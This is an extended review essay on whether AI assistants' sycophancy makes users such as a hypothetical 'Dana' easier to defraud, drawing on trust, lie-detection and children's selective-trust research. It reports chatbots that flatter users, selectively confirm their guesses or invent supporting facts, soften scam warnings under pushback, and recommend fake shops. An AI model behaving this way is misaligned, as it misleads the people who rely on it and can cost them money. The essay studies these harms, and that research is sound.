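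Vigilance may also not work in Dana's surroundings. Harkness (2020) reports Mercier's point that our intuitions about whom to trust evolved among people who got to know each other face to face over a long time. A stranger online offers few of the cues those intuitions rely on. But Dana has talked to the assistant for months, so she may trust it as she would an old acquaintance.

### Why trusting people need not be gullible

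Suppose the assistant did raise Dana's generalized trust, her expectation that most people can be trusted. Most of us would assume this made her easier to fool. Carter and Weber (2010), in *Not Pollyannas*, asked 46 business students which of two equally able managers, one trusting and one suspicious, should interview job applicants after a run of dishonest interviews. Of the 46, 39 chose the suspicious manager.

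Research in Japan had already challenged that assumption. *Trust, Gullibility, and Social Intelligence* (Yamagishi, Kikuchi and Kosugi, 1999) describes experiments in which people with high generalized trust responded more to signs that somebody was untrustworthy. They also predicted more accurately what others would do in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by exploiting the other, but both do better if neither does than if both do. Yamagishi argues that people who look for opportunities outside a safe circle risk exploitation, so they benefit from learning the signs. Once they know the signs, they can trust others with less risk. People who never learn them do better to assume that nobody can be trusted, but they miss opportunities as a result.

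Carter and Weber tested whether more trusting people are better at detecting lies. They filmed business students in simulated job interviews, telling some to be entirely truthful and others to tell at least three substantial lies, and promised every interviewee an extra $20 for being believed. Twenty-nine participants filled in a trust questionnaire and, days later, watched eight of the interviews, four honest and four dishonest. Trust correlated at 0.53 with overall accuracy and accounted for 24 per cent of the variation in sensitivity (d′), but was not significantly related to the criterion (c). Less trusting participants were no less confident in their judgements and were, if anything, more willing to hire the liars.

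This striking result comes from very little data. With 29 people, a correlation of 0.53 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.75, and each person's success at catching liars was measured from four interviews. A later study, *A Registered Conceptual Replication and Extension of Carter and Weber (2010)* (Levine, Markowitz and colleagues, 2024), did not replicate the result. The researchers had set out their plan in advance and expected this. According to FORRT's *Not Pollyannas*, an entry in a database of replications, neither generalized trust nor the prevalence of lies predicted accuracy or truth bias, the tendency to believe people whether or not they are lying.

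*Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* (2025) describes the same replication differently from the database. It agrees that trust was unrelated to accuracy but says that more trusting people showed more truth bias. In signal detection terms, that would mean a higher criterion and an unchanged d′, which is roughly what people fear for Dana. I lean towards the database's account because it seems to follow the replication's own summary, but the effect on bias remains unsettled.

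The 2025 paper reports three studies with 679 participants. In the first, 265 people in Britain answered questions about trust and later judged whether 37 statements were true. A pretest had shown that the statements, such as "Drinking alcohol decreases core body temperature", were hard to judge. More trusting people expected fewer lies from others (the correlation was −0.52), but they were no more likely to call a statement true. Versions with social cues and a courtroom setting gave the same overall result. These findings are a problem for the argument that an assistant lowers people's guard by teaching them that deception is rare. But nobody in the first study was trying to sell the participants anything, and a statement about alcohol and body temperature gives people little reason to suspect anyone's motives.

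So the claim that trusting people are *better* at spotting liars looks weak, but the claim that they are not much worse has fair support. Even if trusting people were better at it, that would offer Dana little comfort. In Yamagishi's theory, people either become trusting because they have learned to spot the untrustworthy, or learn to spot them by taking risks that trust leads them to take. An assistant that is always on her side could make her more trusting without teaching her whom to distrust. Carter and Weber themselves expected that artificially raising people's trust would not improve their lie detection. And if she spends evenings with the assistant instead of with people, some of whom would let her down, she has fewer chances to learn.

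### When flattery gives itself away

The stronger version of the sceptical view is that flattery makes people more suspicious. This claim is usually based on the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994 to explain how consumers deal with advertisers and salespeople. In the model, people respond to an attempt at persuasion using what they know about the topic, the persuader, and persuasion itself, including which tactics people use and why. Their knowledge of persuasion grows with experience. Once a shopper recognises "That jacket suits you" as a sales tactic, they take the remark as information about the salesperson rather than the jacket.

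In experiments published in 2000, Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani tested when flattery makes people wary. They had people judge a salesperson who complimented a shopper. If the compliment came before the purchase, when the motive was easy to see, observers with attention to spare thought the salesperson less sincere. People in the shopper's position, who were busy with the conversation, often didn't draw the same conclusion unless something brought the motive to mind. Suspicion can also be excessive. Kelley Main, Darren Dahl and Peter Darke found in 2007 that shoppers trusted a flattering salesperson less even when the flattery came after they had paid and there was nothing left to sell them.

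Together these studies suggest that people discount flattery where they expect it, as in a shop, but discount it less when they are mentally busy. The stranger who compliments Dana's post and mentions an investment in the same message makes his motive fairly obvious, so what she knows about salesmen might protect her regardless of how the assistant has behaved.

The assistant's flattery could add to that knowledge only if Dana noticed it, and the assistant has no visible motive that would alert her. She might reflect that its developer wants her to keep subscribing, and OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly flattering model in 2025 may have led some users to see praise as a feature of the product. She might also notice very heavy flattery without seeing a motive for it. But if she merely finds the assistant pleasant, she has learned nothing about tactics.

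The two versions of the sceptical view also conflict. If people judge each source separately, then Dana's discovery that her assistant flatters her should make her discount only the assistant's praise. To become warier of the stranger, she must apply what she learned from one source to another, which people rarely do according to the first version. The two versions are compatible if trust is specific to each speaker but knowledge of a tactic carries over to others. That's plausible, since a person who has learned how one card trick works will recognise it when another magician performs it. But it gives up the claim that experience with an assistant changes beliefs about that assistant only, and distrust learned from a manipulative AI might then spread to honest sources as well.

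An older study suggests that flattery from a computer can work even on people who know it is empty. In *Silicon sycophants* (1997), B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had 41 people work with a computer on a cooperative task. Some received praise they believed reflected their performance. Others received praise after learning that it was unrelated to their performance, and a third group received only generic feedback. Compared with the third group, those who knew the praise was empty felt better, thought they had performed better and liked the computer more. Their responses were much like those of people who thought the praise was sincere.

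This is evidence against the hope that Dana needs only to know what her assistant is doing, but it is weaker evidence about her vigilance. Fogg and Nass measured people's mood and their opinions of themselves, the interaction and the computer, and people can like a machine without believing it. They did not test whether flattered participants judged any other source differently, so their experiment is as compatible with the sceptical view as with its rival.

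### Are people vigilant enough for it to matter?

Both sides have assumed that Dana's vigilance was useful to begin with. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian doubts this in *The evolution of testimony*. He accepts that people look out for deception but denies that they often catch it. He cites an average accuracy of about 54 per cent in studies where people judge whether someone is lying, against 50 per cent for guessing.

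Carter and Weber cite a meta-analysis in which people correctly classified 47 per cent of lies and 61 per cent of truths. If Dana, the invented user in the earlier examples, had these average scores, she would flag 47 per cent of lies and 39 per cent of truths. Her d′, the measure of her ability to tell liars from honest people, would be about 0.2, and her criterion, c, would also be about 0.2. The earlier examples gave her a d′ of 1.5. If her real d′ is close to 0.2, an assistant can hardly reduce it much further, and any serious damage would have to come through changes in her criterion or in how she checks claims.

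Lies are hard to detect partly because liars give few signs. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64 per cent of respondents said that liars look away. Michaelian cites a review of 46 studies that tested this. Five found that liars averted their gaze more often, six found that truth-tellers did, and the other 35 found no relationship. Voice pitch and some movements do differ slightly, and lies tend to be shorter and less plausible, but these differences are too small to help much during a conversation.

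Michaelian explains why people detect lies better than chance by adopting an account from the communication researcher Timothy Levine. Levine compares lie detection to a test of a hundred questions, where ten are so easy that everybody gets them right and the rest are so hard that everybody guesses, so the average score is 55. Similarly, a few liars are transparent and most are not, so results depend mainly on the liar. On this account, people trust by default and start checking deliberately when something odd catches their attention. Dana would have no finely tuned ability to detect lies that the assistant could damage, though she might still become slower to treat something as odd.

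Michaelian also disputes the evidence for vigilance that Sperber and colleagues offer. The split-second judgements of faces may be stable, but stability isn't evidence that they are right. When young children prefer a kind puppet's word to a mean one's, the experimenter has already told them which is which. These experiments show that people use information about a source when they have it, but not that they can work out for themselves which stranger is lying.

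People seem to be little or no better at detecting deception by those they know, which weakens the objection that videos of strangers are an unfair test of a faculty that evolved among acquaintances. Yamagishi and Kosugi (1999), in *Cheater Detection in Social Exchange*, found that classmates who had known each other for months could not, overall, tell better than chance who had cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma. Grodniewicz, in *Effective filtering*, notes that many studies of couples, friends and families find lower accuracy than between strangers, along with greater confidence. Others find slightly higher accuracy, but no more than 65 per cent. People may well judge each speaker separately, as the sceptical view holds, without doing so very accurately.

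### Honest speakers and vigilant hearers

If people detect lies so poorly, it is puzzling that they benefit from listening to others. Michaelian answers that most people are honest most of the time, for reasons that have little to do with vigilance. Lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, because the liar has to suppress the facts, keep the story consistent and watch how the listener reacts. It also makes most people feel bad. And although listeners rarely catch a lie at the time, they often discover it later from physical evidence or other people, and the liar's reputation suffers.

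Sperber (2013), in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant*, replies that speakers' honesty is itself largely a result of vigilance. Grodniewicz develops the idea by distinguishing two ways vigilance can filter out lies. It might stop a particular hearer from believing a particular lie, and he agrees with Michaelian that it mostly fails at this. It can also reduce lying over the long term, because some hearers sometimes catch a lie, which makes lying risky, so speakers lie less to everyone. A low detection rate among people who mostly meet honest speakers therefore doesn't show that vigilance has no effect, just as a ticket inspector who seldom finds anyone without a ticket may be the reason most passengers buy one.

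Michaelian's and Sperber's positions are more similar than they seem, since both rely on liars being found out. Michaelian doesn't count later discovery as vigilance, because it needs only an ordinary response to evidence. The two disagree about what would happen if people became less watchful while a speaker was talking. On Michaelian's account, speakers would mostly stay honest because lying would still take effort and risk shame and a damaged reputation, while on Sperber's they would start to become less honest.

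This exposes a harm that no test of Dana alone could reveal. Suppose a lie succeeds with a share m of hearers and brings the liar a gain G each time. When it fails, he pays a penalty P, and every attempt costs him k in effort and unease. Lying pays when

mG > (1 − m)P + k

With G at 100, P at 80 and k at 5, lying brings a gain on average once m exceeds about 47 per cent. If hearers miss 40 per cent of lies, as Dana did in the first example, a potential liar loses 13 on average by trying and has reason to stay honest. If constant agreement made everyone need more suspicion before flagging a message, and they therefore missed 52 per cent of lies, he would gain about 9. An acquaintance who had never thought it worth lying to Dana might then change their mind.

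Professional swindlers differ because they rarely face a penalty. With P at zero and the other figures unchanged, lying is profitable once more than 5 per cent of targets fall for it, so swindlers are already at work. The same drop in vigilance would raise their average profit per attempt from 35 to 47 and probably attract more swindlers. Michaelian's other restraints are also weaker here, because a swindler who leaves the conversation to a chatbot spends little effort keeping the story straight and never has to face the victim.

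People who had never used an assistant would also meet these additional liars. A study comparing users with non-users could therefore find no difference even if both groups were losing more money than before. These losses might shrink somewhat after people had been deceived, since meeting more deception tends to make people more suspicious.

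## The case that the harm comes through overconfidence and a lost second opinion

Dana could lose her savings to the stranger even if the assistant hasn't changed how she judges him. She could also protect herself by sleeping on the idea, looking up the company or ringing her brother, but she does these things only when she has some doubt. A third view is that months of agreement remove that doubt, or that she now takes her questions to the assistant instead, and it agrees with her.

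Suppose that Dana, judging alone, would fall for a share m of deceptive offers. She asks someone about a share q of these before paying, and the adviser talks her out of a share r of those she asks about. The share of deceptive offers that succeed is then

m(1 − qr)

In the first example she missed 40 per cent of deceptive messages. If she asks her brother about half of the ones she missed and he talks her out of 60 per cent of those, 28 per cent of all the deceptive messages succeed. If she becomes so sure of herself that she asks him about only one in ten, about 38 per cent succeed. If she still asks about half, but consults an assistant instead and it talks her out of only 20 per cent, the figure is 36 per cent. A test of how well she spots deceptive messages on her own would give the same result in all three cases.

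This view avoids the most doubtful step in the first one, since it doesn't require Dana to apply what she learned from the assistant to her dealings with strangers. But it does require either that agreement makes people overconfident and overconfident people check less, or that the assistant is a worse adviser than whoever it replaces.

### More certain after a short chat

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, the first involved 1,083 Americans, most of whom discussed gun control with GPT-4o. One group used the unmodified chatbot, another used a version instructed to validate their views, and a third used a version instructed to question those views. A control group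 chatted about cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and healthcare, and used a newer model.

Brief conversations with the validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the questioning chatbots did the reverse. Validation also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They considered the validating chatbots unbiased and the questioning ones highly biased, so they probably felt no need to correct for the agreement.

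The third experiment tested facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave one-sided facts, and others only agreed or disagreed. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in extremity and certainty, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. If the same holds for Dana, praise will keep her coming back, but reasons her plan is sensible will do more to make her certain.

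These results do not show that an ordinary assistant has the same effect. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) note in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that the standard models in these experiments did not affect political attitudes, and that only chatbots with explicit instructions sometimes did. Being certain about gun control also differs from being certain that one can judge a stranger. The inflated self-ratings come closer to the second, as does the finding in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) that one sycophantic conversation makes people less willing to take responsibility in a quarrel.

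### How selected evidence misleads a careful reasoner

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that agreement can make even a perfect reasoner too confident if she doesn't know how the assistant selects what it tells her, so the effect doesn't require vanity.

In their model, a person has some initial evidence, d₀, and forms beliefs p(h | d₀) about which hypothesis h is true. She picks a hypothesis h\* in proportion to those beliefs and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot ignores h\* and reports the next piece of evidence, d₁, as the world produces it. A sycophantic one reports the kind of evidence that would turn up if h\* were true. The user takes d₁ for independent evidence and updates by Bayes' rule:

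p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

With the unbiased chatbot, she gets closer to the truth as evidence accumulates. With the sycophantic one, the chance that she receives a given d₁ is the sum of p(d₁ | h\*) × p(h\* | d₀) over all the hypotheses she might have stated. This is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel, and her belief after the update is, on average, exactly what it was before:

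average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

However, an average can hide large differences between individual cases. Suppose Dana thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the investment is genuine, but it is a fraud. Eight in ten facts about a genuine investment are encouraging, compared with four in ten about a fraudulent one. Each encouraging fact therefore doubles the odds that the investment is genuine, and each worrying one divides them by three. Ten facts chosen at random would typically include four encouraging ones, and her estimate would fall to about 3 per cent. But if she keeps telling a sycophantic assistant that the investment is genuine, she will typically hear eight encouraging facts and two worrying ones, and end up about 98 per cent sure.

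If Dana had said she suspected fraud, the same assistant would have made her almost certain of it. Among many people who start out 60 per cent confident that the investment is genuine and talk to the assistant for long enough, about 60 per cent become convinced that it is genuine and 40 per cent that it is fraudulent, whichever is true. Their average belief hasn't changed, but hardly anyone is still unsure. In this model, agreement makes people more certain of their first impression rather than more gullible, so it helps a swindler only if he makes a good first impression. Swindlers usually try to, for instance by complimenting Dana's post.

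Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 number puzzle. Their 557 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot running GPT-5.1 what they thought the rule was and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. Between rounds, the chatbot gave them another sequence. Someone who guessed "increases by two" might get 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which rules it out.

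| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot, which had no instructions on how to choose, was about as unhelpful as the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. With random sequences, people found the rule five times as often as with the ordinary chatbot. Deliberately contradicting their guesses did not help significantly more than confirming them.

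The confidence figures are less alarming than they look. The ordinary chatbot raised confidence by only about five points, and most of the difference between the groups arose because contrary evidence made the other groups less confident. On this evidence, the assistant mainly keeps Dana from having doubts she should have. The experiment had no group working without a chatbot, and 16 per cent of the random-sequence group left before giving a final rating, compared with 2 per cent of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

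It is also unclear whether sycophancy explains what the ordinary chatbot did. Batista and Griffiths suggest that it may have treated a stated guess as a request for supporting examples. A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to validate their thinking enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, and 11.8 per cent of them found the rule. They did no worse than the group with the ordinary chatbot, which again suggests that compliments matter less than which evidence the chatbot chooses.

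### Knowing that the assistant agrees too much

Dana might protect herself by remembering that her assistant tends to agree with her. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used simulations to test how much this would help an ideal reasoner.

Chandra and colleagues' simulated user starts undecided between a true and a false claim. In each round she states an opinion, and the chatbot privately looks at two facts and tells her about one. With probability π, it chooses whatever will most strengthen the opinion she just stated, even if it has to invent a fact. Otherwise it picks one of the two true facts at random. For each value of π, they simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds and counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the false claim.

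If the user assumed the chatbot was impartial, this happened in almost no conversations at π = 0 and in half of them at π = 1. Even a π of 0.1 made it significantly more common. Limiting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, since a chatbot can mislead by choosing which true facts to mention.

A second kind of user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out both how sycophantic it was and which claim was true. She did much better, but she still reached false certainty significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values, the chatbot agreed with her so regularly that she noticed and stopped relying on it. A chatbot that stuck to true facts misled her more often than one that made things up, presumably because selective use of true facts is harder to detect than fabrication.

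A chatbot can mislead even a perfect reasoner who knows what it might be doing. Chandra and colleagues compare this to Bayesian persuasion, a result in economics. In a standard example, 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least 50 per cent likely to be guilty. The prosecutor chooses an investigation that incriminates all the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. The judge knows this, correctly concludes that an incriminated defendant is 50 per cent likely to be guilty, and so convicts 60 per cent of defendants, twice as many as are guilty. Similarly, an assistant's agreement could more often make Dana confident enough to send money, even if she discounts it correctly.

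According to the model, an assistant that agrees with everything is safer for an informed user than one that does so half the time. That fits the earlier point that flattery puts people on guard only if they notice it. But real people may not act on what they notice. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks both developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. Their transcripts show that both came to suspect the chatbot of sycophancy but kept spiralling.

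In the model, the user gets all her evidence from the chatbot and never consults other sources, such as a newspaper or her brother. This leaves out an important safeguard. Because she has already lost her second opinion, the model probably exaggerates the danger to anyone who still has one.

### Agreeable advice that moves people the other way

Conlon and Schwardmann provide the strongest evidence against this view. They studied the decisions that about 1,500 Americans made after talking to an agreeable chatbot. Each person faced ten decisions from a set of 30. Most involved real money, such as how much to invest in a fund or how much of $3 to give to another participant. People first said which way they were leaning, then decided either straight away or after about three minutes with a chatbot. The chatbot was either an ordinary one or one instructed to help them feel confident in their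 leaning.

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. On average, 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Yet it moved people away from their leanings. Without a chat, people who leaned towards a higher answer ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart from those who leaned towards a lower one. Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth.

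The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, so the overall result did not come from a few unusual ones. The only estimated widening close to statistical significance was in a question about how much people would pay for coffee. Before seeing the results, 82 per cent of 249 researchers predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap.

More sycophancy made the advice less useful. With extra instructions, the chatbot raised the share of supporting considerations to 77 per cent, and nearly all the narrowing disappeared. People who used it ended up about as far apart as those who had decided without a chat, but no further. In this experiment, the ordinary agreeable advice corrected people's leanings better than no advice did.

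That is surprising, because 62 per cent of the considerations supported one direction, and someone who took them all at face value would move further that way. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that opposing considerations carried more weight. They suggest that users expect some slant and allow for it, and so learn something even from biased advice. This is less pessimistic than Chandra and colleagues' model, in which the informed user has to discover the chatbot's bias as she goes. Conlon and Schwardmann also found, in line with their explanation, that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their leanings than those who used it less. That is encouraging for Dana after her six months, though frequent users may differ in other ways.

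The result probably isn't due to an unusually frank chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, and nearly three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in their study. They found no significant upward trend in sycophancy since 2024. Participants rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable.

The results probably differ from those of the number puzzle because the chatbots supplied different information. In the puzzle, the ordinary chatbot offered little besides sequences, most of which seem to have fitted the person's guess. Here, more than a third of the considerations went against the person's leaning, and people may not have thought of some of them. An assistant that calls Dana's plan wise but mentions withdrawal fees still gives her a reason to reconsider it.

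Still, this experiment is consistent with part of the overconfidence view. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people were more confident that they had made the best decision. They had some reason to be in tasks with a correct answer, since their accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. But their confidence also rose in tasks without a correct answer, where we can't tell whether it was justified. Participants had no one else to consult, so the experiment didn't test whether the more confident ones would have been less likely to seek a second opinion.

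No one was trying to deceive the participants, either. The researchers wrote the default task description that came with each opening message, while Dana would describe the investment as the stranger had described it to her. Conlon and Schwardmann also accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity is at stake, as in politics.

### From confidence to being deceived

An overconfident Dana is easier to deceive only if her confidence changes what she does. Research on false news gives some reason to think it might. In *Overconfidence in news judgments is associated with false news susceptibility* (2021), Lyons, Montgomery and colleagues found that about three in four Americans overestimated how well they could tell real headlines from false ones compared with other people. More overconfident people visited untrustworthy websites more and were worse at telling true claims about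 current events from false ones.

These are correlations, and people who pay little attention to the news may be worse at judging it and less aware that they judge it badly. The study also measured people's confidence in their ability to spot falsehoods, which is different from confidence in a particular opinion. Someone can be certain about gun control, or that she is right about her brother, and still ask for help with an unfamiliar investment.

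Confidence can also protect people. If Dana has decided that the stranger is a crook, being sure of it will help her resist a month of friendly messages. Overconfidence therefore does the most harm when her first impression is wrong, which is also when agreement does the most harm in Batista and Griffiths' model.

### Asking the assistant about the stranger

The assistant could also make up for any overconfidence by being easy to ask. It is available at midnight and never sounds impatient, so Dana may show it offers she would not have bothered her brother with. If she asked it about 90 per cent of the offers that would otherwise fool her, and it talked her out of 90 per cent of those, about 8 per cent of deceptive offers would succeed, compared with 28 per cent with her brother's help. Whether the assistant harms or protects her depends largely on how good its advice is.

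Many people use assistants to check for scams. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, a company newsletter, estimated that scam checks accounted for about 15 million ChatGPT messages a month. It cited a poll in which 36 per cent of American adults had used AI to help spot a scam, though only 16 per cent of older Americans had. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. These usage figures are the company's own estimates, and 15 million messages a month is not many for a service with hundreds of millions of weekly users.

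Someone who pastes in a message and asks whether it looks like a scam already has doubts. If the message is fraudulent, a sycophantic assistant will give the right answer by agreeing with those doubts. Someone who has no doubts and asks only which account to take the money from is at more risk.

Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, tested whether an investor's enthusiasm weakens an assistant's warnings. Seven models responded to twelve investment offers, six of them fraudulent or otherwise impossible to recommend, in 3,360 conversations. Half the conversations opened with a neutral request for an assessment, and half with an investor already keen on the offer. GPT-4o, one of the seven models, also rated the strength of each warning from 0 to 5.

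The investor's enthusiasm did not weaken the models' warnings. For the six bad offers, warnings averaged 4.64 with an enthusiastic investor and 4.57 with a neutral one, and no model endorsed any of these offers in its first reply. When the investor pushed back, for example by claiming to have done some research, some models softened their warnings a little. GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by 2.33 points, while Claude's and Gemini's became slightly stronger. Models went from withholding an endorsement to giving one in only 9 of 3,350 cases.

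People did worse than the models at the same job. When Powdthavee asked 1,201 American adults to act as the adviser, they initially endorsed 13 to 14 per cent of the bad offers. Of those who gave a warning, 16 to 26 per cent reported dropping it under pressure, depending on the type of offer and how the conversation had opened, compared with 0 to 8 per cent for the models. The models were also less likely to endorse sound investments, so they were more cautious in general. But they rarely warned against sound investments, so they could distinguish them from bad ones.

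If these figures applied to Dana, replacing her brother with an assistant would make her safer. But her brother has some advantages over people in a survey, because he may know how much she can afford to lose and can ring again the next day. Most of the bad offers were also blatant, such as one promising 40 per cent a year with no volatility, and Powdthavee acknowledges that real fraud is rarely so obvious. The models differed more on legal but risky investments, where Gemini's warnings averaged 1.93 and Claude's 3.60. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

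The keen investor in the experiment also gave the model the same description of the offer as the neutral investor did, including every warning sign. Dana might leave those out because she doesn't recognise them or has already explained them away. Even an assistant that never softened a warning could then miss the fraud. And these models hadn't spent months agreeing with the investor. When Powdthavee added instructions to maximise user satisfaction, the warnings became 0.44 points weaker, though they never disappeared.

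Real messages are harder to judge than tidy descriptions. Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, had models sort 2,742 texts, many from screenshots posted online, into scams, legitimate messages and uncertain cases. The best models got about 65 per cent right. The models tested were older, and the people labelling the texts had themselves marked 802 as uncertain. A careful assistant would often have to tell Dana that it cannot know whether a message is a scam, and she might take that as permission to go ahead.

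A good warning also has to reach Dana in time. *Beyond Detection* argues that assistants should be judged partly on whether they step in before the harmful request and whether they correctly identify what is wrong. People seem to heed such warnings. In simulated phone calls, *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) found that AI warnings at each stage of a scam raised suspicion more than a single alert or none. But unlike Dana, the participants knew that any call might be fraudulent.

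Assistants can also send people to swindlers without being sycophantic. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a November 2026 test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots about 151 brands, including where to buy their products online. Perplexity showed risky shops in 15 per cent of its answers, ChatGPT in 8 per cent and Gemini in 4 per cent. Some of the shops imitated real retailers or used the names of defunct ones, and others sold knock-offs. Of the answers that showed a risky shop, 57 per cent recommended it, 34 per cent listed it without comment and 9 per cent warned against it.

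The questions expressed no opinion about any of these shops, so the chatbots had nothing to agree with. Making the chatbots less sycophantic would not fix the problem, because even a perfectly frank assistant can mistake a fake shop for a real one.

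## Do warmth and agreement outweigh accuracy? Studies of children

Whether Dana listens to the stranger, her brother or the assistant depends partly on how she weighs a pleasant manner against a record of accuracy. Psychologists have studied that choice closely in young children. Children suit these studies because an experimenter can invent a word that none of them has heard, and so control nearly everything they know about the person who teaches it. Their choices also give some idea of how people weigh kindness against accuracy before they know much about salesmen and swindlers.

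### Two speakers and a new word

In *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*, Koenig and Harris (2005) used what has become the standard procedure. A child first watches two people name familiar objects. One gets every name right and the other gets every name wrong, for instance by calling an apple a house. The experimenter then brings out an object the child has never seen and asks which person the child would like to ask about it. One speaker calls it a "snegg" and the other a "yoon", and the experimenter asks the child what it is called. A child who ignored the speakers' records would choose each speaker about half the time.

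In the original experiment, four-year-olds expected the accurate speaker to be right again, preferred to ask that speaker and believed the answer. Three-year-olds did not, although they trusted speakers who knew the names of things over speakers who didn't. Children may develop this ability before four. Sobel and Finiasz (2020), in *How Children Learn from Others*, reviewed 63 papers covering 6,525 children and concluded that even the youngest groups seemed to have it.

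Young children can track how accurate a speaker has been in some detail. Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007) found that three-year-olds trusted only a speaker who had never made a mistake, while four-year-olds could also tell a speaker who was right 75 per cent of the time from one who was right 25 per cent of the time. In *Preschoolers continue to trust a more accurate informant 1 week after exposure*, Corriveau and Harris (2009) found that children still preferred the more accurate speaker a week later.

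Older preschoolers can even reconsider what someone told them earlier. Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020), in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, had 42 five-year-olds watch two women disagree about which of two strange objects was a "Mido". Only after this did one woman name familiar things correctly and the other name them incorrectly. When the experimenter asked which object was the Mido, 29 of the children chose the one the accurate woman had pointed to, and 16 of those 29 explained their choice by how well the women had named things.

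If Dana caught her assistant endorsing nonsense, she could in principle reconsider its earlier verdicts in the same way. But she would have six months of conversations to review, while the children had to remember only one claim from each woman, and Schütte and colleagues excluded any who forgot which woman had said what.

So far this supports the sceptics, who think people judge each source separately. Children even judge the same person differently for different purposes. Schütte and colleagues cite an experiment in which children turned to a strong person for tasks that needed strength and to a knowledgeable person for facts.

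### Before children understand lies

Children are much worse at rejecting inaccurate information when only one person is talking. *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children* (Mou, Mu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which two-year-olds followed an unreliable person's hints that contradicted their own experience. In another, three-year-olds still believed someone who had given them false information about a hidden object eight times.

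How the deceiver communicates also seems to matter. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* describes two experiments in which an adult misled three-year-olds about where a sticker was. Children tended to keep looking in the wrong place if the adult said the sticker was there or pointed to the spot. If she only put a marker or an arrow there, they were more likely to learn to look elsewhere. Mascaro, Morin and Sperber (2017), in *Optimistic expectations about communication explain children's difficulties*, suggest that preschoolers often overlook deception because they trust what people tell them, and that this trust helps them learn.

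Dana's situation is more like that of these children than that of the children in the standard experiment, because she has no one to contradict the stranger unless she calls her brother.

Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, traced the order in which children acquire defences against deception. In the first study, children as young as three preferred a kind speaker's word to a mean one's. In the second, only children aged at least four understood that a known liar's statements were false. In the third, children heard that a speaker meant to deceive them. They began to recognise the lie at around four and improved until about six.

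Children therefore prefer kind people before they understand lies. That preference protects them against openly nasty people, but it helps friendly liars. Unlike these children, Dana has understood lies for decades. Michaelian's objection also applies here, because real liars are not labelled as liars.

*Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests* reports that at about age five, children also start to mistrust people who stand to gain from misleading them, such as opponents in a competitive game. This defence would be more useful to Dana, but she has to notice that the stranger stands to gain.

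### Kind or competent

Experimenters can also make children choose between a mean speaker who is right and a kind one who is wrong. Tong, Wang and Danovitch (2020), in *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust*, combined 51 studies of children aged three to six in three meta-analyses. When speakers differed only in knowledge, or only in traits such as kindness, children showed a medium to large preference for the more knowledgeable or more likeable one. When the two cues conflicted, three-year-olds showed no preference for the knowledgeable speaker, but four- to six-year-olds consistently preferred that speaker.

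Those findings seem to favour accuracy, at least from the age of four, but a well-known set of experiments points the other way. *When do children trust the expert?* (Landrum, Mills and Johnston, 2013) describes introducing preschoolers to two men with different expertise. According to *Young children trust kindness over expertise* (Jarrett, 2013), the men were twins, one an expert on eagles and the other on bicycles, and they gave conflicting names for obscure objects. When neither man was nicer than the other, four- and five-year-olds showed a modest preference for the relevant expert.

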